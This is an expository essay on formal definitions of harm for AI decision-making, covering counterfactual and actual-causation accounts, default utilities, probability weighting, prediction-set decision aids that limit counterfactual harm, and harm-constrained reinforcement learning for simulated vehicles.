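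They deal with preemption by using Joseph Halpern's definition of *actual causation*. An act caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the act, while we hold some other facts as they actually were. For Alice, the test works as follows:

1. In fact, Alice robs Bob, Eve doesn't, and Bob has no clubs.
2. If we change only Alice's act and let everything else follow, Eve robs Bob and he still has no clubs.
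3. If we hold fixed that Eve did not rob Bob, and then change Alice's act, Bob keeps his clubs.

The third step shows that Alice caused the loss. If Bob's utility is 1 with clubs and 0 without them, and the default is 1, the harm is 1.

Richens and colleagues get the same answer by comparing outcomes along chosen causal paths. Alice's act affects Bob both directly and by changing what Eve does. They follow only the direct path, which leaves Eve's behaviour as it was.

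The modeller has to choose the path, and Richens and colleagues use two stories to show why. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same equations, but Alice seems to harm Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore measure the direct harm of the theft and the total harm of the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. But their own definition allows a similar freedom, because it treats the stories alike unless the modeller chooses different default utilities.

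Bob's crash has the same structure as Alice's robbery, since hitting the fence prevented the worse crash. If we hold fixed that the driverless car did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been fine without the turn into the fence. With a default of 1, the driverless car therefore harmed him.

The manufacturer can answer that doing nothing would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues allow for this by defining *strict harm*, which requires, as a third condition, that the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If it could also have alerted him, and he is right about his driving, it strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options belong in the model.

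*Quantifying Harm* leaves the third condition out of its formula on the grounds that it rarely matters, but it does matter for this car. With only two options, the formula gives hitting the fence a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and doing nothing a harm of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the injury from the fence were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, the harms would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a car that minimised harm would drive into the stationary car. Restoring the third condition, as the paper permits, reduces the harm of hitting the fence to zero and prevents this.

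Perry's case of the two merged fires also remains a problem, though in a new form. Under Halpern's definition, the fires together are the cause of the loss, and each fire is only part of that cause. So whoever lit the first fire still did no harm, unless we also count parts of causes.

### An officer who could not have saved his soldier

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues argue that this definition implies harm where there is none. In one example, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't attempt a rescue, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

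The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the first sniper did not shoot. If we hold that fixed and suppose the officer enters the water, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction was an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, since otherwise the sniper did no harm either. The officer therefore harmed the soldier too. The third condition doesn't rule this out, because a rescue attempt would have led to the same outcome, not a worse one.

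Neither paper by Beckers and colleagues contains a reply to this example. Beckers and colleagues could accept the verdict and add that harm need not involve blame. But the officer's choice made no difference to the soldier, and the step that makes the officer responsible is the same step that correctly makes Alice the cause of Bob's loss.

The second example uses the golf clubs again. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice, who knows nothing about the plan and owes Bob nothing, decides not to give him her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But with that default, Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her own clubs. Lowering the default solved the problem for Batman and Robin, but here it would mean that Eve didn't harm Bob either. Separate defaults for Alice and Eve would avoid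 this, but the definition sets a default for the situation, not for each act. Richens and colleagues instead make keeping the clubs Alice's default action.

In another of their examples, a thief takes money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague then replaces it. Bob ends up at the default utility, so under the definition the theft did not harm him.

Their last objection is that finding an actual cause can mean searching through every alternative act and every set of facts to hold fixed, which is impossible for a model with a continuous range of doses, such as the aripiprazole model. Beckers and colleagues expect that most models used to assess harm will have few variables. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* adapts Beckers and colleagues' account to an AI system's internal model by using the expected outcome of a decision, given that a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome.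 This quantity is much simpler because it requires no search for facts to hold fixed.

### Four patients who would have died anyway

Richens and colleagues calculate harms of 0 and 0.1 for the two treatments with the same survival rate, while *Quantifying Harm* gives 0.16 and 0.2. Both sets of figures come from the same model with three hidden traits. On each treatment, 20 of every 100 patients die, and we can sort those deaths by what would otherwise have happened.

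| Patients who die on the treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated but lived on the other treatment | 16 | 6 |
| Would have died under every option | 4 | 4 |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, so they count the first row. *Quantifying Harm* compares each treatment with every alternative and uses the utility of being cured as the default, which adds the second row. At this point the treatments are tied at 16 patients each.

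The last row breaks the tie. Treatment 2 killed four patients before the disease could. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them, they would have lived without treatment 2, so it caused their deaths, and its total is 20. The four patients on treatment 1 died of the disease and would have died without the treatment, whichever other facts we hold fixed, so treatment 1's total stays at 16.

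Treatment 1 therefore comes out ahead only because of four patients whom neither treatment could have saved, which is a strange reason to prefer it. In the vaccine experiments, people worried much less about deaths among children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

Comparing an action with every alternative does solve another problem. *Quantifying Harm* objects that if the default action is no treatment, treating nobody counts as harmless and so looks preferable to treatment 2. Of every 100 patients, 50 would die untreated. Under the paper's own measure, treating nobody harms 46 of them, all but the four who would die under every option.

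This objection holds against a rule that only minimises harm. The agent that Richens and colleagues propose also values survival, so it prefers treatment 2 to no treatment when λ is below 3. But their aripiprazole example uses values of λ up to 100, and an agent so averse to harm would let the 50 patients die.

They raise their own objection to comparing a drug with whatever would have been best for each patient. Researchers usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo. If a drug works less well than another for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, not harmful. The broader comparison also makes a drug's harm depend on which other drugs are available. If treatment 2 went off the market, the harm of treatment 1 would fall from 0.16 to zero, although the same patients would die on it. A doctor with both drugs available may want the first figure, while a regulator deciding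 whether treatment 1 is safe probably wants the second.

### Surgery or medication

The choice of default utility can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Quantifying Harm* describes a patient whose medication keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her completely (utility 1) but has a small probability p of killing her (utility 0).

If the default is 1, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 whenever surgery would have worked, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery causes a harm of 0.5 whenever it kills her, because she would otherwise have been stable, so its expected harm is 0.5p. (The paper gives 0.5 for the medication and p for surgery, which leaves out the minimum in its formula but ranks the options the same way.) If p is below 0.5, surgery has lower expected harm and higher expected utility.

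Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for years and is used to living with it, so the default is 0.5. The medication then does no harm and surgery still does 0.5p. Someone who minimises harm will choose the medication, however small p is.

| With p = 2% | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Expected harm, default 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Expected harm, default 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |

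*Quantifying Harm* presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that we shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. That seems sensible when the risk is substantial. But the rule would also reject a cure with a one-in-a-million risk of death, even though the patient might reasonably want it.

Minimising harm alone causes the reversal, which would also occur if outcomes were compared with those of a default action. With the medication as the default action, the two harms are again 0 and 0.5p. A harm-averse agent would still choose surgery at p = 2% unless λ were above 48.

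Some evidence suggests that people's defaults move in this way. *Quantifying Harm* cites experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between the same gambles in high-reward and low-reward settings, even though they knew the setting didn't affect the odds. Rigoli and colleagues explain this as a change in utilities, but a change in the default would explain it equally well.

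### A risk too small to count

Averaging harm over realisations can also conflict with what people want. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, a manufacturer must decide how fast its driverless cars should travel. One trip in a million ends in a fatal crash at the speed limit, and one in two million at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. Most customers want the faster car, even after hearing the figures.

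With a default of 1, the expected harm of the faster car is about 0.5, because one trip in two million kills someone who would have survived in the slower car. The expected harm of the slower car is about 0.1, from the delay. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower car, as does maximising expected utility.

To match people's preferences, the paper borrows *probability weighting* from psychology. It replaces each probability with a weight, and defines

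weighted expected harm = Σ w(probability of the realisation) × harm in that realisation

If people treat a chance of one in two million as zero, the faster car has a weighted harm of 0 and the slower one still has 0.1, so the faster car counts as less harmful.

This reproduces the preference, but it would be a dangerous rule for a manufacturer. Over 100 million trips, the faster cars would kill about 50 more people, and none of those deaths would count under the formula. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that agents who ignore states with small probabilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one. They also refuse every bet on the states they ignore. Airbags are such a bet, since they help only in a crash.

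The weighted total also depends on how much detail the modeller includes. Recording the weather and the traffic splits the realisation in which everything goes well into many rarer ones. With enough detail, each of these would fall below the threshold, so the delay would not count towards the total either.

### Adding up harm across people

A policy affects many people, so evaluating it requires a way to combine the harm to each. The simplest method is to add up the harm, and *Quantifying Harm* argues that even this improves on adding up utilities. In one example, Billy, a healthy man, is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless they receive different organs. Killing Billy for his organs would end one life and save five. The paper takes everyone's current state of health as the default and concludes that killing Billy harms him and that leaving him alone harms nobody.

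That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula unless we set the patients' default very low. They are alive now and will die if the hospital leaves Billy alone, whereas killing him would save them. If their default is staying alive, leaving Billy alone harms all five of them. In the example of the two treatments, the paper set the default at being cured because effective treatments existed. An effective treatment also exists in Billy's case, but it requires murdering him, and the modeller has to know that this is wrong before choosing the default.

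Using a default action handles the case more directly, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. If the default is to leave Billy alone, killing him brings five units of benefit and one of harm, so a harm-averse agent would kill him if λ were below 4.

*Quantifying Harm* also suggests protecting groups by listing in advance those that a policy should not single out, and adding a penalty if the average harm in any of them exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. Suppose a new road does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, so the average harm is 0.01. If all 1,000 live in the same neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average there is 0.5, which would trigger the penalty. Billy could count as a group of one, but the penalty depends on each person's expected harm, so the city could avoid it by choosing the 1,000 victims by lot from the whole population.

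### Five million headaches

Adding up harm runs into trouble when small harms fall on very many people. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, considers three events:

- one person dies prematurely;
- five million people each have a moderate headache for a day;
- five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross argues that most of us are committed to giving up the belief that one death is worse than any number of headaches. People will drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, so ordinary intuitions rank five million headaches as worse than the risks of five million such drives. They also rank those risks as worse than a single death. If "better than" is transitive, five million headaches are worse than one death.

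*Quantifying Harm* presents the three judgments as circular and tries to resolve the circularity with probability weighting. The risks seem worse than a death in a scenario involving poisonous gas over a city, because people exaggerate small risks that are new and frightening. They seem better than headaches in a scenario involving driving, where people treat the risk as zero. On this view, the risks in the two scenarios are different events with different weighted harms, so the judgments are not circular.

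The explanation may be right about psychology, but it doesn't answer the argument. Five million risks of one in a million amount to five expected deaths, which is worse than one death even if we don't exaggerate small risks. So only a weighting that sets the risk of driving to zero matters, and about five people would still die on the way to the pharmacy. Someone who wants to resist Norcross has better options. According to *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, his argument is ineffective against non-consequentialists, who don't judge acts only by how good their results are.

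### Spreading a risk or concentrating it

Policies can also distribute the same expected harm in different ways. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, ask how a society would divide one unit of harm among 100 equally deserving people. Bob could bear all of it, Bob and Chloe could toss a coin for it, or all 100 people could draw lots.

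They assume that people exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones, and that a policy's perceived harm is the sum of everyone's weighted probabilities. One standard weighting function is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. If α is one half, the totals are:

| Who bears the risk | Expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Two people, 1/2 each | 1 | 0.87 |
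| Three people, 1/3 each | 1 | 1.05 |
| 100 people, 1/100 each | 1 | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that for this function the coin toss between two people always has the lowest perceived harm. The weighting curve bends downward below a probability of about 0.37, where dividing a risk among more people raises the total, and upward above it, where sharing the risk equally lowers the total. At most two people can each have more than a 0.37 chance of bearing a single unit of harm, because three such chances would add up to more than 1.

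Some real policies look like this. Lethal injection machines in some American states had two switches for two executioners. A computer chose at random which switch would deliver the drug and then erased the record, so each executioner had a 50% chance of having killed the prisoner. The American military once left men uncertain from age 18 to 26 whether they would be drafted, and later concentrated the risk on 20-year-olds.

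### How people judge and how they ought to

Heidari and colleagues insist that they are interpreting policies, not recommending them. They also exclude cases like Billy's, because their model compares only policies with the same total harm. *Quantifying Harm* goes further by building weights into a measure meant to help choose between policies, so it needs a reason to think the weights are right as well as common.

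People's weights are sometimes clearly mistaken. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose as a result. A modeller can also choose weights to fit almost any judgment. People ignore the risk of a crash in the speed example and exaggerate the risk from gas in the headache example, and a model doesn't explain much if its weights can be chosen after seeing what people judged.

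*Quantifying Harm* does offer a possible justification. People may accept the risks of driving because they value being able to drive wherever they like as part of a normal life, whereas nobody values living near a factory that makes poisonous gas. This is a good reason to treat the two risks differently, but the utilities should account for it. If driving is given a higher utility, the trip can be justified even when the deaths are counted, and the manufacturer still has a reason to fit airbags.

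### Doing without the word

All these difficulties support Ben Bradley's view that we should drop the concept of harm. He thinks preemption and the difference between harming and failing to benefit are very serious problems for the comparative account, and that no rival account has done better.

Other philosophers think the concept can be repaired. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes that harming someone is just negatively influencing her well-being. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh separates harm from the act of harming. On this account, a person suffers harm if her well-being falls or if she is in a bad state, such as pain. Bob's injury is then a harm whatever else the car might have done, and whether the car harmed him is a separate question. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard comparative account and argues that moral theorists can keep using it to classify some acts as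 harmful.

Engineers can follow Bradley's advice more easily than philosophers can. A developer could report that treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, that 10 of those 20 would have lived untreated, and that 16 would have lived under some other option. Each figure has a clear meaning within the model, and the developer can penalise whichever one matters for the decision without calling it harm. A court applying a law that forbids "harm" would still have to choose which figure to use.

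## A decision aid that misleads experts who would have been right

Choosing a default is easier when a program only advises someone, because the natural comparison is with the same person working alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez studied programs that show an expert a short list of possible answers and require the expert to pick one. Such a program does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list.

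*Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 people in which participants did better when they had to choose from the decision aid's list of answers than when they could always override it. But this restriction stops an expert who knows the right answer from giving it if it isn't on the list.

### Fifteen answers corrected and five spoiled

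Suppose an expert would get 75 of 100 cases right alone.

| | Right with the list | Wrong with the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Wrong alone | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Out of 100 answers, the list corrects 15 that the expert would have gotten wrong and leads the expert to get 5 wrong that would have been right, so accuracy rises by 10 points and the harm rate is 5%. Expectation-based harm is zero because the expert does better on average with the list.

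As in a drug trial, researchers can't tell from the totals alone how many wrong answers would have been right without the list. But they have more information here, because they know the right answer to each case and which answers each list leaves out.

### How the program builds a list

The program uses a classifier, which gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the top label and every other label that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold the developer chooses. (The paper writes λ for this threshold, which is unrelated to harm aversion.) Suppose the scores for a blurred photograph are 0.55 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.15 for bear, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other labels. With t = 0.8, the list is dog and cat. With t = 0.9, it also includes bear. At t = 0 it contains only the top label, and at t = 1 it contains every label, so the expert is in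 effect working alone.

*Conformal prediction* is a standard way to choose the threshold. The developer takes examples with known answers that the classifier did not train on, and finds the threshold at which the lists contain the right answer for, say, 95% of these examples, with a small correction for their limited number. Lists for new cases will then contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, provided the new cases come from the same source as the examples. This holds even for a poor classifier, which produces longer lists. Statisticians call these lists *prediction sets*.

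Omitting the right answer from a list does harm only if the expert would have found that answer without the list. If the lists omit the right answer only for photographs that nobody could recognise, they harm no one. Straitouri and colleagues therefore choose the threshold by counting cases of harm instead of omitted answers.

### The harm of a list

Suppose an expert working alone gives the answer ŷ to a case with features x and right answer y. The harm that the list would have done is

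h(x, y, ŷ) = E[max(0, 1{ŷ = y} − 1{Ŷₜ = y})]

Here 1{ } equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and Ŷₜ is the answer the expert would have given with the list. E averages over whatever remains unknown about the expert and the case. This is per-realisation harm, where a right answer has a utility of 1, a wrong answer has a utility of 0, and the default is the expert working alone. H(t) is the average of this harm over all cases.

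Richens and colleagues start from what happened with the program in use and ask what the expert would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues object that under this definition, someone would have to deploy the program, and perhaps do harm, to estimate how harmful it is. They instead start from the expert's unaided answer and ask what the list would have changed.

However, the two definitions give the same average. In the table, 5 of the 15 wrong answers with the list would have been right without it, so the harm of each is 1/3 and the average is 15% × 1/3 = 5%. Of the 75 right answers without the list, 5 would have been wrong with it, so the harm of each is 1/15 and the average is 75% × 1/15 = 5%. We can therefore estimate either average from any data that lets us estimate the other. The definitions differ when we judge a single decision. A patient misdiagnosed by a doctor using the list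 would want to know the probability that the doctor would have been right without it, which is 1/3.

### What experts do with a shorter list

Estimating the harm without deploying the program requires an assumption about how experts respond to lists. Straitouri and colleagues consider two.

The stronger assumption is *counterfactual monotonicity*: if an expert would pick the right answer from a longer list, they would also pick it from any shorter version that still includes it. Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list, so under this assumption, an expert who is right alone can go wrong with the aid only if its list omits the right answer. The harm is 1 in those cases and 0 in all others. A developer can therefore measure it by running the classifier on old cases that experts judged alone and counting those where the expert was right but the list omits the right answer.

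The assumption is plausible because removing wrong answers should make the choice easier. But a doctor who would have made the right diagnosis might take the list as a reason to doubt it if it appears beside a single alternative. No experiment can rule this out, because we can't observe how the same doctor would diagnose the same case both with and without the list.

The weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, is that for any given image, experts are at least as accurate on average with the shorter list, as long as it includes the right answer. Individual experts may still do worse. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people different lists. In the data from the 2,751 participants, it held except when the images were too easy. Straitouri and colleagues had too few answers per image to test each image separately, so they grouped images of similar difficulty.

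Under the weaker assumption, the data give only a range for the harm. Let A be the share of cases in which the expert is right alone and the right answer is off the list, and let B be the share in which the expert is wrong alone and the right answer is on the list. Then

A ≤ H(t) ≤ A + B

The lower limit holds because experts can't pick an answer that isn't on the list. The upper limit concerns cases where the right answer is on the list. In those cases, the harmed experts are among those who go wrong with the list, and under the assumption, no more experts go wrong with the list than alone.

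In the table, suppose the right answer is missing from 10 lists, 5 in cases the expert would get right alone and 5 in cases the expert would get wrong. Then A is 5% and B is 20%, so the harm is between 5% and 25%. A trial of the list would narrow this range. It would show 15 wrong answers, but 5 of them can't be cases of harm because the expert would have been wrong anyway. The harm is therefore at most 10%.

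The upper limit on harm can be far too high. The full list does no harm by definition, yet its upper limit equals the share of all cases that experts get wrong on their own. With the best classifier and the hardest images in the experiments, the upper limit was about 23% at every threshold, so under the weaker assumption, no threshold could be guaranteed to keep harm below that level.

### Keeping average harm below a limit

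To keep average harm below a chosen limit α, Straitouri and colleagues adapt a method called *conformal risk control*. Under the stronger assumption, it works as follows:

1. Collect n cases with known answers, along with an expert's unaided answer to each.
2. For each threshold, count the cases in which the expert was right but the list would have left out the right answer. Call this number k.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

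The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. With 199 cases, k can be at most 9 for a limit of 5% and at most 1 for a limit of 1%. Longer lists leave out fewer answers, so every higher threshold is also acceptable, and the developer can choose the most accurate of them.

Under the weaker assumption, the procedure must limit A + B. As the lists get longer, A falls and B rises, so the developer divides α between them. This gives a lowest and a highest acceptable threshold, though sometimes no threshold satisfies both limits.

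The guarantee limits harm only on average, across both new cases and the sets of examples the developer might have collected. An unlucky set can therefore produce a threshold that leads to more harm than the limit allows.

### Tests on noisy photographs

The first experiment used 32,431 answers from 145 people, who had labelled distorted versions of 1,200 photographs with one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or oven. Straitouri and colleagues left out one of the four levels of distortion because people performed poorly at it. They built lists with five classifiers, used 10% of the images to set the threshold and the rest to test it, and repeated this 50 times with harm limits of 1% and 5%. These participants had answered without lists, so a statistical model predicted how accurate they would have been with lists. The second experiment used 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who chose from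 lists, and supported the same conclusions.

Every threshold below 1 did some harm. The procedure usually kept harm within the limit, but it often rejected thresholds that would also have done so. Using more examples to set the threshold reduced this problem.

On the hardest images, people alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the best classifier, VGG19, was right 84.6% of the time. We can also estimate from the published figures how much harm VGG19 would do if it showed only its top label. The upper limit of 23% would then be the share of answers the label corrects plus the share it changes from right to wrong. The first share is larger by 7.5 points, which is the gain in accuracy, so the label corrects about 15% of answers and changes about 8% from right to wrong.

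Somewhat longer lists were more accurate and less harmful. The most accurate thresholds caused roughly 1% harm, just enough for the stricter limit to exclude them. Accuracy therefore conflicts with reducing harm only beyond those thresholds, where even longer lists reduce harm but also lower accuracy. The conflict was minimal on the easier images, where people alone were right 86% or 90% of the time.

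These results come from people naming everyday objects, and Straitouri and colleagues say the method needs testing in fields such as medical diagnosis. Their measure also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which would be a serious flaw in diagnosis. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the idea to a game about fighting wildfires. The 1,600 players scored about 30% higher when a program narrowed their choices, but the researchers tuned the program for the average score, not to limit harm.

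### Starting from the expert's own list

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) reversed the order, so the expert proposes a list first and the program then removes some answers and adds others. Harm occurs when the expert's list contained the right answer and the final list doesn't. The limit applies to the share of the expert's correct lists that lose the right answer this way. In the earlier table, that share would be 5 out of 75, or 6.7%, instead of 5%.

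This harm can be measured without assuming anything about how people behave, because both lists are on record. But the measure leaves out the expert's final decision. On the most distorted photographs, people's two most common answers included the right one 80% of the time. With a harm limit of 5%, the combined lists included it 90% of the time and were shorter, averaging 1.49 labels instead of 2. In a test on synthetic patient records, GPT-5 raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis from 87% to 93% and shortened the lists. The weaker GPT-4o also reached 93%, but only by lengthening the lists from about 2 diagnoses to 3.

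*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested what people do after seeing the program's list. Fifty participants estimated the number of shapes in a cluttered picture, over 1,000 rounds in total. They saw the picture for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. They then saw an AI model's suggestions, looked again for half a second and revised their guess. After each round, the program adjusted its threshold based on whether it had left out a right answer the participant had already given.

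In the version with a 5% limit, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the program left it off its list, and 5.1% of the time when the program kept it. The 5.1% casts some doubt on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that nobody abandons a right answer that is still on the list, but doesn't refute it, because seeing the picture a second time may have changed some people's minds.

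### Advice that people can ignore

Most AI advice comes through conversation rather than as a list of options. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate how often users who would have been right alone were wrong with an AI model's help. The rates were 8.6% with GPT-4o and 12.3% with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the harm with GPT-4o occurred when its advice was correct, so counting only wrong advice would miss it.

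This finding also casts doubt on a related assumption that Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) make in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* to predict how a new diagnostic model would affect patients without another trial. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, though they note that this can fail if doctors act against the predictions. An existing trial can refute the assumption, by showing that patients did better on average when the model was wrong, but can't confirm it.

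Averages can sometimes prove harm in individual cases. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice, most of it wrong, almost stopped saying they didn't know. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without advice but got fewer right, so the advice must have prevented some correct answers.

### Who bears the average

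A 5% limit on average harm does not protect every expert or every case. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have a rare disease that the classifier leaves off its lists, and that a doctor working alone would have recognised it in 5 of them. The program meets the limit but harms half the patients with that disease. Straitouri and colleagues warn that harm could differ in this way between demographic groups. Skilled users may also be harmed more. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that users of all skill levels lost about the same share of their right answers, so those who had more right answers lost more of them.

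Setting a separate limit for each group requires enough cases from each. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) tested a program that decides which skin-cancer patients need urgent care. They counted it as harm when a severe case got only routine follow-up. The program made no such errors in 42 cases of a rarer cancer, but because Li and Yu were testing many versions of it at once, they could not rule out an error rate as high as 21.6%.

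Hospitals may also weigh the errors an aid causes differently from patients. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) give an invented example in which an aid for reading scans finds 25 cancers per 1,000 patients that the clinician would have missed, but causes her to miss 10 that she would have found. They assume that reviews would identify 80% of the cases where the aid caused a miss but only 1% of those where it led to a detection, and that a clinician who seems to have deferred to a machine risks discipline and a lawsuit. With the costs they assign, the clinic is better off without the aid, even though 15 more cancers per 1,000 patients would then go undetected.

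## Learning agents that act over many steps

A decision aid offers one list for one case, but a driverless truck makes hundreds of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Engineers often train such systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in one state after another and receives a numerical reward for the results. The program uses these rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every state, which is meant to maximize the expected total reward.

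To judge harm over a sequence of actions, we need a default policy instead of a single default action, and we have to decide when that policy takes over. Chance also affects every step, so we have to decide whether the same random events, such as gusts of wind or skids, occur both in the future where the agent acts and in the one where the default policy does.

### Crashes that braking would have prevented

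*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) applies per-realisation harm to vehicles that learn to drive in a simulator. The usual way to make such a vehicle safe is to limit its expected *violations*, such as driving into a wall. During training, the program raises the penalty for violations until the vehicle meets the limit.

This method works poorly when some violations are unavoidable. If a vehicle starts close to a wall at high speed, no policy can prevent a crash, so the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Developers therefore often start vehicles only in easy states, such as standing still in the middle of the track. The vehicles then get little practice near the limits of safety and may behave badly there.

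Vaskov and colleagues instead penalise only the violations that a default policy would have avoided or made less severe. Their default is to brake as hard as possible. They compare each learned policy with a default policy instead of a default level of well-being, because someone would have to work out such a level from the vehicle's possible states and movements. Let V be the furthest a vehicle goes past the wall, with a negative V meaning that it stays clear. Ignoring the discount that gives later events less weight, the harm in one realisation is

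max(0, V(learned) − max(0, V(default)))

| Learned policy | Default policy | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m clear of the wall | 0.3 m clear | 0 |
| 0.5 m past the wall | 0.3 m clear | 0.5 |
| 0.5 m past the wall | 0.8 m past | 0 |
| 0.8 m past the wall | 0.5 m past | 0.3 |

Without the inner max in the first two rows, a vehicle would count as doing harm if it passed closer to the wall than the default would have, even if it never touched the wall.

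The program makes this comparison from every state the vehicle visits. At the moment of impact, braking no longer helps, so a comparison from that state alone would show no harm. A comparison from a second or two earlier would show that braking could have prevented the crash. The program uses the largest harm along the route, with later harm discounted.

For each comparison, the simulator returns to the chosen state and runs the default policy with the same random noise, but only for a few steps. For the rover described below, it runs five steps of half a second each, then uses a learned estimate of how badly the default policy does on average from there. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much these steps count relative to the average. The method therefore compares outcomes within a realisation for at most the first 2.5 seconds, and uses an average for what the default policy would have done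 after that.

### Three limits on the same vehicle

The paper compares this limit with two weaker ones that also use the default policy. If we count crashes and ignore their severity, the three limits are:

- **Overall average:** the learned policy crashes no more often than the default across all starting states.
- **Average from each state:** it crashes no more often than the default from any state it visits.
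- **Per-realisation harm:** it never crashes in a realisation where the default would not have.

Suppose braking would lead to a crash in 10 of 100 runs. A learned policy avoids 8 of those crashes by steering but causes 8 new ones by cornering too fast. It still crashes 10 times, so it meets the limit on the overall average, although it does harm in 8 runs.

The limit for each state may detect this. If all 8 new crashes begin at the same bend, the learned policy does worse from there than braking does, so it breaks the limit. But if all 100 runs start from the same state and differ only in how slippery the road is, which the vehicle cannot see, both policies crash 10 times from that state, and only the per-realisation limit rules out the learned policy. Of the three limits, one holds nothing fixed, the limit for each state holds the state fixed, and the per-realisation limit holds everything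 fixed. They correspond to different choices of G in the family H(G).

The per-realisation limit can also rule out a policy that is plainly safer. Suppose braking would lead to a crash in 5 of 100 runs, and swerving in only 1, a run where braking would have worked. Swerving results in four fewer crashes, but the limit forbids it because the permitted harm is zero. This is the same problem as the safer gun in Russian roulette, but the rule is even stricter, since no number of prevented crashes can make up for the one that swerving causes.

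### A rover and a truck

Vaskov and colleagues tested the limits on two simulated tasks. In the first, a rover drove round a U-shaped track whose grip varied from run to run. The rover received only a noisy measurement of the grip, and the simulator added noise to the rover's steering and acceleration. The default policy was to brake and steer towards the centre of the track. In the second, a truck parked a trailer whose wheelbase it could not observe. The default policy was to brake without turning the wheel, and the penalty for a collision rose with the truck's speed.

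They trained each vehicle with several kinds of limit, with one version that measured the size of violations and another that only counted them. They then tested each policy from 20,000 random starting states. The default policy could not avoid a violation in half of the rover's starting states and 22% of the truck's. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy did harm.

| Limit used in training | Rover, by size | Rover, by count | Truck, by size | Truck, by count |
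|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expected violations, easy starts only | 10 | 5 | 18 | 16 |
| Overall average no worse than default | 6 | 4 | 23 | 19 |
| Average from each state no worse than default | 5 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| No per-realisation harm | 5 | 2 | 11 | 17 |

The per-realisation limit produced the best policy for each vehicle. Among runs that braking would have kept safe, the best rover reached its goal safely 99% of the time and the best truck 93%. With a limit on size, the truck trained on the overall average did so only 79% of the time, even though it met that limit.

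Training against harm reduced harm, as expected, and the truck also had the fewest and least severe violations of any kind. The extra comparisons added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the truck's.

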